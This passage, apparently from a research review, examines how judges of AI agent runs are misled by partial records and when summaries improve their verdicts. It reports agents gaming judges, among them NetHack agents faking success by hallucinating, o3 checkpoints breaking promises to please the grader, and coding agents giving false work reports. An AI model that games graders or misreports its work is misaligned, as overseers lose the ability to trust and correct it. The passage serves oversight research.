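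A loss of information can also be harmless until something else in the record rewards the agent for exploiting it. The office agent's runs A and B have the same tally, so training on the tally alone would not favour the late backup in run B. If the record also included the time taken, and delaying the backup saved time, training would favour run B.

### Differences in value that leave no trace

Part of the problem is that standard training interprets the verdicts as if the judge had seen everything. Suppose the developers instead know exactly what the judge believes after each record. In the installation example, they can learn from the verdicts that:

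0.6 × value of a quiet success + 0.4 × value of a hidden failure = 1.4

The true values, 5 for a quiet success and −4 for a hidden failure, fit this equation, but so do −1 and 5. A developer who settled on the second pair would train the agent to prefer hidden failures to any kind of success, and no number of comparisons would reveal the mistake.

Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom the ambiguity. It consists of every change to the returns that some set of step rewards could produce and that averages to zero under each of the judge's beliefs. They prove that the verdicts determine the true returns except for the ambiguity and a constant added to every run's return. The constant doesn't affect training.

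The ambiguity vanishes when no change except zero meets both conditions. Suppose the log also records how long the installation took, and that the time doesn't affect its value. After a long silence, the judge thinks success is only 20% likely, and the rating falls to −2.2. This gives a second equation:

0.2 × value of a quiet success + 0.8 × value of a hidden failure = −2.2

Only 5 and −4 satisfy both equations, so the developers can now recover the true values even though the judge never finds out what happened in any silent run.

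In the NumPy task, assuming that returns are sums of step rewards is enough to recover the value of a quiet NumPy installation. The judge can fully identify the other runs, and the ratings of those runs determine the value of stopping after Python. The developers also know what the judge believes about silence, so they can then work out the value of the quiet installation.

Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations. They used a program as the judge, and it supplied exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of runs, so there was no sampling error.

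| Task | Chance of success | Judge's belief after silence | Standard training | Training that used the judge's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries and shows errors | Stops after the driver (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Skips the installation | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Produces a long log | Installs quietly (best) |

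Standard training led to the wrong policy every time, while training that used the judge's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases. The ambiguity disappears in the NumPy task but not in the CUDA task, so the researchers attribute the one success with CUDA to luck.

These simulations confirm the theory in tasks designed to illustrate it, but in practice developers would have to estimate what each judge believes. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. When ambiguity remains, some of the returns that fit the verdicts can lead to even worse policies than G_obs does.

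### Beliefs about features

Few people could assign a probability to every run that could have produced a given log. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead assume that a judge thinks in terms of features, such as whether a program is simple or contains a security flaw. Each run has a true strength for every feature, and the judge has a belief about that strength. The judge's rating is the sum of the believed strengths, each weighted by how much the judge values the feature.

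In one of their examples, a judge rates four blocks of code. The judge misses a security flaw in block 4.

| Code block | Security flaw | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 (true strength: 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Because the judge believes that none of the blocks has a security flaw, the ratings would be the same whether the judge penalised flaws or rewarded them. A return function that rewards security flaws therefore fits the feedback perfectly.

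Now suppose the developers add a fifth block that is valid and has a flaw the judge notices. The judge believes blocks 4 and 5 differ only in this flaw, so the difference between their ratings shows how much the judge dislikes it. The judge still misses the flaw in block 4, but the developers can infer the right value and apply it there.

More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible run can be written as a weighted combination of the features the judge believes are present in the records. The weights can be negative. The judge therefore needs to recognise each important feature in some runs, but doesn't have to understand every run.

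The developers also need to know what the judge missed. If they assumed that the judge had noticed the flaw in block 4, the four original ratings would suggest that the judge doesn't care about security flaws at all.

Nobody has a complete list of the features a person uses. Lang and Forré show that developers could use a broader model instead, as long as it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the judge's real beliefs allow. If this broader model has no ambiguity, it gives the right returns. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but their purely theoretical paper doesn't test the idea.

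### Agents that learned to look successful

Researchers have seen trained agents exploit partial views. Lang and Forré describe a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judged it from video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, which rewarded the wrong behaviour. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

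*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, using a judge that saw only the game's text messages. These messages, such as "The door opens," appear on about 10% to 20% of screens. The judge, the language model Llama 2, compared pairs of messages, and a reward model learned from its choices. Agents trained on this reward alone scored higher than agents trained directly on the game score.

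Training on the judge's preferences also made agents less likely to kill their pet than training on the score did. Agents trained on the score killed it 99.4% of the time, because doing so earned points, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on the judge's preferences. A judge with a partial view can therefore guide training better than a complete and exact score that measures the wrong thing.

However, the judge compared single messages, so it couldn't know how often the agent had already seen them. Klissarov and colleagues divided the reward for a message by a factor that grew each time the message reappeared. When they removed this correction, agents got stuck in endless loops, pursuing armour and weapons they couldn't use.

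A more elaborate failure appeared when the agent had to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. Agents that received both the judge's reward and a reward for completing the task were credited with success about 30% of the time, but almost never left the first level. They had learned to kill a particular monster and eat its corpse, which caused hallucinations. If they then stayed peaceful near another monster, it might look like the Oracle to them, and the program that checked for success would mark the task complete.

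The agents exploited the program's partial view, not the language model's. The program checked whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle, but not whether the agent was hallucinating. Agents trained only on the reward for completing the task never found this trick, probably because they lacked the survival skills that the judge's reward teaches. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because the two rewards caused the problem only when combined.

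Small details can determine whether an agent exploits a gap. When the researchers reworded the judge's prompt without changing its apparent meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. When they kept the original prompt but stopped counting success during hallucinations, agents still completed the task, though less often.

### Following the grader

In the examples so far, an agent can exploit a judge's partial view without knowing anything about the judge. A more capable model might learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning.

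This tendency is hard to measure because a model that does whatever its grader rewards and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks by any means and company leaders who wanted honesty. For the other, they swapped these preferences.

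Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to complete a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewarded task completion | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader's supposed preference much more closely. It already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the main effect came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report.

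They also used harmless differences in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 evaluations, later versions of the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, company leaders and EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the model's choices changed much less over training, which makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear in some evaluations but small or uncertain in others.

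Højmark and colleagues did not test whether a partial view makes this tendency stronger, because they did not vary how much the grader could see. But the tendency could make a partial view more dangerous. An agent that reasons about what the grader can see might exploit a new gap in the record the first time it meets one, whereas an agent that has only learned from past rewards must find the gap by chance before training can reinforce its use.

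## When a shorter record gives better verdicts

In several recent experiments, judges with ordinary limits on their attention reached better verdicts from a summary than from the full record. Extra steps can distract a judge, although leaving out a step can hide a fault. Blackwell's result that an ideal judge never gains from a summary doesn't apply to such judges, because it assumes unlimited attention.

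### Information that a limited judge can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of information that depends on the reader. The paper gives the example of an encrypted message, which in standard information theory contains as much information as the plain text because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message therefore increases the information that reader can use, even though it adds none in the standard sense.

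Let Y be what the judge has to predict, such as whether a run succeeded, and let X be the record. V is the set of rules that the judge is able to use for turning a record into a prediction. Then:

usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise the judge can achieve without the record, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve with the record. If the judge gave the true answer a probability of p, its surprise is −log₂ p, which is 0 bits if it was certain and right, and 1 bit if it thought the chances were even. If V contains every possible rule, the difference between H_V(Y) and H_V(Y | X) is the standard measure of information. Processing the record can increase this difference only if V is limited.

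Suppose half of the office agent's runs make the backup first, like run A, and half make it last, like run B. The full log shows the order, which is one bit of information. A hurried reviewer who reads the log gets the order right 75% of the time. A program then writes a one-line note stating the order, and the note is wrong in 5% of runs. The reviewer believes the note, and so gets the order right 95% of the time.

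| Record | Information it contains about the order | Reviewer's accuracy | Information the reviewer can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 1 bit | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| One-line note | 0.71 bits | 95% | 0.71 bits |

The note loses more than a quarter of the information but gives the reviewer almost four times as much usable information. This is only possible because the program can find something in the log that the reviewer tends to miss. A summariser no more capable than the judge may still find it by reading the log in small pieces.

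Xu and colleagues assume that a judge can always ignore the record when predicting, so a record can't make its predictions worse on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which restates the theory, points out that a record can still mislead in a particular case. If a judge would have given the right answer a 50% chance without the record, but reads it and becomes 90% sure of the wrong answer, the record contributes −2.3 bits. Real judges may not be able to ignore distracting material, so a longer record could make their predictions worse on average too.

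### One decisive screenshot among many

Wan and colleagues tested whether extra material distracts a judge. They chose 123 runs by computer-use agents in which one screenshot was enough to show whether the agent had completed the task. The judge, a small model called Qwen3-VL-8B, always received that screenshot. The researchers then added either other screenshots from the same run or noise images that took up the same number of tokens but contained nothing readable.

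Adding screenshots from the run lowered the judge's F1 score from 68% to 61%. Recall rose slightly, but precision fell from 56% to 45%, so by the end more than half of the runs the judge passed had failed. With noise images instead, the F1 score stayed level up to eight images and then rose, perhaps because the extra tokens let the model do more computation. The drop therefore came from the content of the added screenshots rather than the length of the input.

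The test favours a short record, because the researchers already knew which screenshot mattered. Normally the judge has to find it. SeekJudge, the system Wan and colleagues built, separates finding the evidence from reading it. One model plays four roles:

- **Condense** compares the screenshots before and after each step and writes a few lines about what changed.
- **Ground** identifies the button or other element that each click hit.
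- **Seek** reads the resulting text timeline. It then either gives a verdict or chooses a screenshot and asks a question about it, for up to eight rounds.
- **Analyze** answers each question from that one screenshot.

No role reads more than two images at a time. The judge starts with a summary but can return to the full record, and the researchers measured how much this helps. They used two larger models for the comparison, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro reading the timeline and Gemini 3.0 Flash reading the screenshots.

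| What the judge could use | F1, success of the run | F1, faulty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline, with questions about screenshots | 74.9% | 45.7% |
| Timeline only | 72.6% | 38.7% |
| Timeline without the notes on what changed | 67.1% | 34.3% |

Having the judge return to the screenshots added 2.3 points when it judged whole runs and 7.0 when it judged individual steps. The timeline alone was nearly enough to tell whether a run had succeeded, but it left out more of what the judge needed to find faulty steps.

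How a judge reads a run may also affect what an agent learns. Wan and colleagues trained agents with different judges and checked the same runs against the benchmark's own rules. With CUAJudge, an existing method that reads many screenshots together, the judge's pass rate rose by 30.1 points during training, but the pass rate under the rules rose by only 5.1. With SeekJudge, the increases were 13.7 and 9.5 points. Agents trained with CUAJudge seem to have learned mainly how to satisfy the judge. But the two methods differ in more than their input, and the rules can also be wrong. On another benchmark, the rules and a model judge disagreed about 71 runs, and a person who didn't know which verdict came from which sided with the judge on 48 of them.

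### Notes in place of screenshots

*Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries with raw records more directly. Its system, CRATE, judges agents that operate a phone. For each step, a model receives the task, the screen before the action and the action. It notes anything on the screen that is relevant to the task and describes what the action does. The model then reads all the notes with the final screenshot, lists the task's conditions and looks for evidence that the agent met each one.

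The researchers tested two models on 62 runs from a real phone, of which 24 had succeeded and 38 had failed. They gave each model three versions of the record.

| Judge | Record | Successes passed (of 24) | Failures passed (of 38) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Notes and final screenshot | 22 | 8 | 0.815 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | All screenshots and actions | 24 | 26 | 0.649 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Final screenshot only | 15 | 2 | 0.731 |
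| GPT-4o | Notes and final screenshot | 19 | 7 | 0.760 |
| GPT-4o | All screenshots and actions | 19 | 8 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4o | Final screenshot only | 11 | 1 | 0.611 |

With all the screenshots, Qwen judged 50 of the 62 runs successful, including 26 that had failed (a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.48). It did better with only the final screenshot. GPT-4o judged well from the raw screenshots and made just one fewer error with the notes.

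A comparison of CRATE with the SPA-Bench judge, which reads a whole run at once, shows a similar pattern on 116 runs from another benchmark, AndroidWorld. With Qwen, CRATE scored 0.833 and the SPA-Bench judge 0.623. With GPT-4o, they scored 0.756 and 0.750. The two methods use different instructions, so the record may not account for all of Qwen's gain.

A weakness of CRATE's notes is that the model writes each one without seeing the screen after the action, so it describes what the action should do. If a tap fails, the judge can find out only if the next note records that the screen hasn't changed.

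The judge in *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) had more to decide: whether a web agent had completed its task, whether the agent had seen the evidence that the task required, and whether that evidence supported its answer. In one run, a user with no technical background wanted a beginner's course in data analytics. The agent recommended one as suitable for beginners without opening the course page.

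Nam and colleagues have a model write down the text and visual details in each screenshot. The judge then checks the agent's claims against this written evidence. They compared the judge's verdicts with human labels, using the same runs and the same judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B, for every kind of input.

| What the judge read | Agreement, 1–17 steps | Agreement, 18–34 steps | Agreement, 35–50 steps |
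|---|---|---|---|
| Written evidence | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, reduced in quality | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Eight screenshots at a time, with text from earlier ones | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Eight screenshots at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

These differences are large, but none of the alternatives was a full record at full quality. The judge couldn't take in a long run all at once, so the researchers had to shrink the screenshots or divide them into groups. Developers with long runs face the same choice, so the comparison is realistic, but it doesn't show how the judge would have done with every screenshot intact.

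Written evidence also caused errors. In one run, the agent recommended a table with a round top and slim legs, and the product photo showed both features. The written evidence omitted them, so all three judge models tested on that run failed to recognise that the answer was fully supported. The main judge agreed with people less often on tasks that depended on visual details (86%) than on the other two types of task (93% and 95%).

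### Choosing an agent's next step

A summary can help during a run as well as after it. In *PRInTS*, Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to guide agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. The agent proposes four possible next steps, and the model scores them and picks one. The model also keeps a running summary, which it updates after each step using the previous summary, the latest tool result and the new step.

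The researchers gave the scorer different records of the run so far and measured how often the agent's final answer was correct. The table shows averages over three sets of questions.

| What the scorer read about earlier steps | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| No scorer | 36.0% |
| Full history | 39.5% |
| Last four steps | 39.9% |
| Last two steps | 44.1% |
| Last step | 42.2% |
| Running summary | 47.2% |

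The summary beat the full history by 7.7 points. Keeping only the last two steps achieved more than half of that gain, so removing old material accounted for much of the benefit. On FRAMES, one of the three sets, the last two steps beat the summary by 61.0% to 58.7%. The scorer was trained with summaries as input, which may have put the full history at a disadvantage. The results also measure the scorer's judgement only indirectly, through the agent's answers.

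### Books judged from summaries of their parts

OpenAI researchers had used summaries to help human judges several years earlier. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so it summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. At each level, people compared two candidate summaries, and a reward model learned from their choices. Above the lowest level, they judged the candidates against the summaries they were made from rather than the book itself. Having people read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per comparison.

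OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presented book summarisation as a test of how people could supervise AI on work that is hard or slow to evaluate. The AI summaries were sensible, and about 5% were as good as those written by people. But the AI summaries often left out important details or missed the wider context. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best-rated summary from the model trained on people's choices covered his presidency but omitted his childhood and family life, which the best human summary included. A version trained only to imitate human summaries mentioned someone called Laura, who had breast cancer, without explaining who she was.

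The method makes errors of this kind hard to correct. If a lower-level summary omits or invents an event, a higher-level summary that does the same looks correct to the judge. Rewards also didn't pass between levels, so training didn't penalise a passage summary for dropping a detail that became important 20 chapters later. Similarly, a summary of one part of an agent's log might leave out an error message about a locked folder because it seemed trivial, and a judge reading a higher-level summary wouldn't know that the agent had tried to delete current files.

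Wu and colleagues kept every intermediate summary, so a person who doubted a particular fact could trace it back to the original text. This helps catch invented facts, but a judge has no reason to trace something the summary never mentions.

They also found that summaries of earlier passages gave the model better context for later ones than the earlier text itself. The full text contained more information, but the model couldn't read enough of it at once.

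### Which questions the summaries answered

How much usable information a record contains depends on the question being asked. The padding test and the main CRATE experiments scored only whether the agent completed the task, and *PRInTS* scored only final answers. The gains in these tests therefore don't show that the summaries preserved the order of events, near misses, intent or procedure.

If CRATE's method were applied to the office agent's five runs, its notes might preserve some of the differences between them. The notes follow the order of the steps, so a judge could tell run A from run B if the notes mention the backup. In run C, a note would probably describe the blocked command as deleting the folder, and the judge would need the next note to learn that the command failed. Runs C and D would look the same, because CRATE doesn't use the agent's written reasoning and its note-writer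 is told not to guess. A judge might catch the false statement in run E by noticing that no earlier note mentions checking the backup.

*EVIDENT* comes closer to testing procedure, since its judge looks for claims that the agent never verified. The judge found 27 runs by a Gemini agent that seemed successful but lacked the required evidence, and three human reviewers all agreed with it on 25 of them. Written evidence can therefore preserve signs of at least one kind of procedural failure. But the reviewers looked only at runs the judge had flagged, so the study doesn't show how many such failures the judge missed.

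Yang and colleagues also tested a safety version of their system, CRATE-S. Its notes describe anything on the screen that affects safety and mark each step as risky or not, using a list that includes deletions, privacy violations and harmful content. The judge decides from the notes alone whether the run was unsafe. The researchers compared this judge with one that read the actions and screenshots directly, on 102 safe and 102 unsafe runs.

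| Judge | Record | Unsafe runs flagged (of 102) | Safe runs flagged (of 102) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Screenshots and actions | 25 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Safety notes | 68 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Screenshots and actions | 53 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | Safety notes | 92 | 68 |

The notes made Qwen much better at telling unsafe runs from safe ones. The gap between the shares of unsafe and safe runs it flagged grew from 13 to 42 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap barely changed, from 22 to 24 points. GPT-4o caught more unsafe runs mainly because it flagged more runs of both kinds.

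Both models remained poor at finding the first unsafe step. The notes raised Qwen's score from 17.6 to 28.8 and GPT-4o's from 20.6 to 27.1, on a scale where 100 means naming the exact step every time and an answer five or more steps away scores 0.

This is partial evidence that summaries can preserve more than whether the task succeeded. But the note-writer had a list of risks to look for, and notes written to check whether the task was completed might have left them out. The study also doesn't report separate results for near misses or for steps taken in the wrong order. The two kinds of judge differed in their instructions as well as their records.

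### Whether stronger judges still benefit

The results for GPT-4o suggest that a better reader needs less help. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, provide a broader test, with 931 phone-agent runs labelled by people, six judging methods and five models. Four of the methods give the judge clearly different records:

| Judge model | All screenshots | 48 sampled screenshots | Last screenshot and a summary of the steps | Final screen only |
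|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.8% | 90.9% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 90.8% | 82.8% | 76.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7% | 86.0% | 87.2% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.1% | 85.7% | 84.9% | 81.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 82.2% | 84.9% | 86.1% | 78.1% |

The two models that read complete sets of screenshots best, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained nothing from the summary, and GPT-5-mini did much worse with it. The other three did 2.5 to 4.8 percentage points better with the summary. The methods give the judge different instructions, so small differences between columns mean little. Given all the screenshots, Qwen was 80.1% accurate here but only 58% accurate in the CRATE experiment. The runs and instructions differed between the two studies, but Qwen's accuracy does not always collapse when it is given all the screenshots.

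Even the stronger models scored higher with fewer, sharper screenshots when the budget was fixed. Wang and colleagues compared 16 fairly sharp screenshots with 192 very blurred ones on about the same budget. GPT-5-mini scored 91.2% with the 16 and 86.6% with the 192, and Qwen scored 86.5% and 82.3%. The 16 screenshots are also a summary, but they were sampled at regular intervals rather than chosen by a model for their importance.

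When the record was too short, evidence was again missing. The researchers examined 48 runs that GPT-5-mini misjudged under at least four of five methods. In 12 of them, the judge relied too heavily on the last screenshot and missed mid-run evidence that the agent had completed the task.

A stronger judge can also select what to read. On Wan and colleagues' human-labelled benchmark, the coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, judged whole runs with an F1 of 77.9%. The trained 9-billion-parameter version of SeekJudge scored 74.2% at roughly a hundredth of the cost, and a human expert scored 82.2%. For a developer who needs verdicts on thousands of training runs, the cheaper judge may be the better choice even if the expensive one doesn't need a summary.

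The direct comparisons between summaries and raw records all used models from 2024 and 2025, so they may overstate how much the best current judges need summaries. But they also used short runs. The longest in *EVIDENT* had 50 steps, while the machine-learning run that Pilditch and colleagues examined produced almost 13 million tokens. A judge that can read 50 screenshots without a summary may still need one for a run of millions of tokens.

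## Choosing what a summary must keep

Any judge needs a summary of a run of several million tokens. Based on the earlier definitions, whoever writes it should list the questions the judge must answer to reach a verdict, then keep everything that would change an answer.

A summary is good enough for a question if runs with the same summary always have the same correct answer. The shortest such summary is a list of the answers, but then whoever wrote it has already judged the run, and the judge cannot check the result. A useful summary therefore contains the evidence for each answer. For example, it gives the times of the backup and the first deletion rather than the words "backup made correctly".

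### Four fields that separate the five runs

Suppose the office drive's owner has four questions. Did the backup come before the deletions? Did the agent try to delete current files? If so, did it know what they were? Was everything it told the owner true? Four added fields provide the evidence:

| Added field | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D | Run E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times of the backup and first deletion | 9:02, 9:05 | 9:20, 9:05 | 9:02, 9:05 | 9:02, 9:05 | 9:02, 9:05 |
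| Failed attempts and their targets | None | None | Deletion of current files | Deletion of current files | None |
| Reason recorded before the attempt | None | None | "This is the old archive" | "Clearing everything is quicker" | None |
| Claims with no evidence in the log | None | None | None | None | "I have checked the backup" |

If a summary omits the times, runs A and B look the same again. Omitting the reasons makes C and D look the same, and omitting the claims does this to A and E. Omitting the failed attempts also removes the reasons attached to them, so A, C and D all look the same.

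The times should come from the system that ran the commands, because an agent could misreport them. The recorded reason is weaker evidence than the other fields, since it may not be the real one.

### How existing methods choose

The table was easy to design because the five faults were known in advance. Methods for real runs need a general way to choose, and one option is to keep whatever bears on the task. WebJudge, a system for judging web agents from Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, works in three steps:

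1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, such as the location and rating of a restaurant.
2. A model describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those that reach a set threshold.
3. A model decides whether the agent succeeded, using the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the full list of actions.

Xue and colleagues compared WebJudge with human labels on runs by six agents, using 300 tasks on 136 websites. With GPT-4o as the judge model, WebJudge agreed with the human labels 83.6% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a judge that saw only the final screenshot and 73.9% for one that saw all the screenshots and the agent's final answer. Xue and colleagues attribute the last result mainly to false statements in the agents' answers, which WebJudge leaves out. WebJudge's advantage over that judge may therefore come as much from removing misleading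 text as from choosing good screenshots.

WebJudge takes its key points from the task description. If the owner's backup rule appears only in a company handbook, the key points will not include it, and a screenshot that shows a side effect may get a low relevance score.

Another option is to protect signs of failure. LiteTrajEval, the system with a 50,000-character limit from Phan and colleagues, does this with fixed code:

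1. Rules label each step's output as normal, a warning or an error. A language model drafts these rules beforehand from the outputs of earlier runs.
2. The code compacts bulky outputs and replaces repeated text with a reference to the earlier copy.
3. If the run is still too long, the code shortens the longest normal outputs first, then warnings and finally errors. Each label has a minimum length, which is greatest for errors.

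The steps stay in order, so a judge could still see that the backup in run B came late. The code would give the most protection to the error message from the locked folder in runs C and D. But the false statement in run E causes no error, so the code would treat it as normal text and shorten it early.

Phan and colleagues tested the system on two sets of failed runs. The rules alone found a problem in 56.8% of the runs in one set and 31.0% in the other. With GPT-5-mini judging the shortened runs, these figures rose to 97.7% and 89.6%. In the runs it flagged, the judge located 83.1% and 82.1% of the human-marked faults to within three steps, compared with 45.4% and 59.2% for AgentRx, an existing method. Every run had failed, so the test couldn't measure how often the judge would flag a good run. The researchers also didn't give the same judge the full runs, so the effect of the shortening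 alone is unknown.

A summary can keep every error and still omit the mistake that matters, because some mistakes produce no error. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent whose instructions required every flight in a booking to have the same cabin class. At step 25 of 49, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight. A series of failed payments followed, and the agent handed the customer to a human. A summary that kept the payment errors but dropped the cabin rule would lead the judge to blame the wrong step.

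TRAJDEBUG has a model write three versions of each step, with limits of 3,000, 1,200 and 600 characters. All three must keep any constraints and plans, and must copy names, numbers and error messages exactly. When the system examines a step, it reads that step and its neighbours in the most detail and distant steps in the least.

Qi and colleagues measured how often the system found the earliest mistake responsible for a failure. On two sets of runs, averaging 29 and 120 steps, it was right 38.6% of the time. When they cut the text at a fixed length instead, accuracy fell to 17.6%. But when they simply gave the same model the cut text and asked for the mistake, it scored 30.1%, only 8.5 points below the complete system. The large drop therefore partly reflects how heavily the system's other stages rely on the three versions.

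They also found that a list of errors can mislead. Annotators marked 381 errors in 50 failed runs, almost eight per run. Of the 331 that did not cause the failure, agents later fixed 62%. A summary that reports an error should therefore also report whether the agent fixed it.

A fourth method decides what to keep by working backwards from later use. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression*, designed it to shorten the history that an agent reads while it is still working. Before each new step, code traces back from every pending operation to the pieces of information it needs. It then gives each piece one of four marks:

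| Mark | What the reader sees | Possible use for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The original text or value | The target of the blocked command |
| Summary | A short account of the meaning | The owner's long email about which projects have ended |
| Pointer | A link to the stored original | The list of 40 files in the backup |
| Drop | Nothing | Repeated progress messages |

If the code can't determine what a later operation will need, it keeps the exact text. It also looks up similar successful runs and keeps at least as much detail as they did.

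On 147 tasks, agents using this method scored 87.6 and used about a quarter fewer input tokens than agents that read their full history, which scored 72.6. Zhuang and colleagues did not test the method on judges, but a developer could adapt it by tracing back from the judge's questions instead of the agent's pending operations.

The four methods protect different things, and the researchers tested them in different ways:

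| Method | What it protects | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| WebJudge | Screenshots relevant to the task | Agreement with people on whether the agent succeeded |
| LiteTrajEval | The order of steps, warnings and errors | Finding faults in failed runs |
| TRAJDEBUG | Constraints, plans and exact values | Finding the mistake behind a failure |
| Workflow-aware compression | Whatever later operations need | The agent's own success |

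None of these tests had a judge choose between two runs, and none measured whether the judge could recognise a near miss or a deliberate shortcut.

### Links to the full record

Even a long summary may not answer a question its writer didn't foresee. If the summary links to the full record, the judge can look there for missing evidence and may be able to tell apart two runs with identical summaries.

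A pointer can't replace a summary either, since the reader learns nothing from it until they follow it. In Zhuang and colleagues' method, if one operation uses the meaning of a text and another retrieves the original, the code keeps the exact text because neither a summary nor a pointer is enough.

The judge also needs a reason to open the link. SeekJudge can look up individual screenshots, but a judge that reads a plausible summary of run E may see nothing worth checking. Random checks don't depend on suspicion. If an agent makes one false claim in every run and the judge checks 5% of claims at random, the chance of catching at least one false claim in 20 runs is 64%.

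The link must lead to a stored copy that the agent can't edit. A link to the live backup folder would show its current contents, and someone may have completed the backup since the run. Zhuang and colleagues check the stored item's identity, version and checksum, which is a short code that changes if the content does. If any check is inconclusive, the reader gets the exact text.

### Combining verdicts on single steps

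Some judges avoid long inputs by looking at one step at a time. Their verdicts must then be combined, and a poor rule for combining them can undo the benefit. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents on 133 tasks in simulated iPhone apps. The tasks averaged 8.4 criteria each, such as placing an order or sending a message.

One version of the judge reviewed the whole run, while another reviewed each screenshot separately and counted a criterion as met if any screenshot seemed to show it. Compared with human labels, the single-screenshot version wrongly counted 188 criteria as met, and the whole-run version wrongly counted 79. The single-screenshot version also agreed less with people, scoring 0.51 to 0.61 compared with 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

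Small errors add up under this rule. If a judge wrongly marks a criterion as met in 1% of screenshots, and the errors are independent, it will do so at least once in 39% of runs with 50 screenshots. The rule also credits steps the agent later undid, such as adding an item to an order. Jang and colleagues did not measure how much each problem contributed. The single-screenshot judge also lacked context, which may have caused some of its mistakes.

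Different criteria need different rules:

| Kind of criterion | Example | How to combine the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Must happen at some point | The owner approves the deletion | Met if any step shows it |
| Must be true at the end | The old files are gone | Use the final state |
| Must never happen | The agent tries to delete current files | Failed if any step shows it |
| Must happen in a certain order | The backup comes before the deletions | Compare the times of the steps |

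If the criterion is that something must never happen, the same 1% error rate would fail 39% of clean runs. Checking each flagged step again, along with the steps around it, would remove some of these false alarms.

### Who writes the summary

Fixed code always produces the same summary from the same run and can't invent events, but it detects only what its rules cover. A separate model can detect more, but may omit or invent details. Zhuang and colleagues use both. Models write the short summaries, while code determines which fields must keep their exact text and rejects any summary that lacks a required fact or a traceable source.

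The agent can also write the summary itself. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that users often see only the agent's final report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 such reports from real coding sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In one session, the agent said it had fixed a database so that the missing tables would exist, but its new code discarded every instruction for creating a table.

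*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, includes 679 cases in which an agent misrepresented what it had done. False claims can also pass from one agent to another. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites documentation in which Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can repeat sub-agents' claims without verifying them.

The most serious false claim is that a failed task succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and measured how often it occurred in failed runs from two benchmarks:

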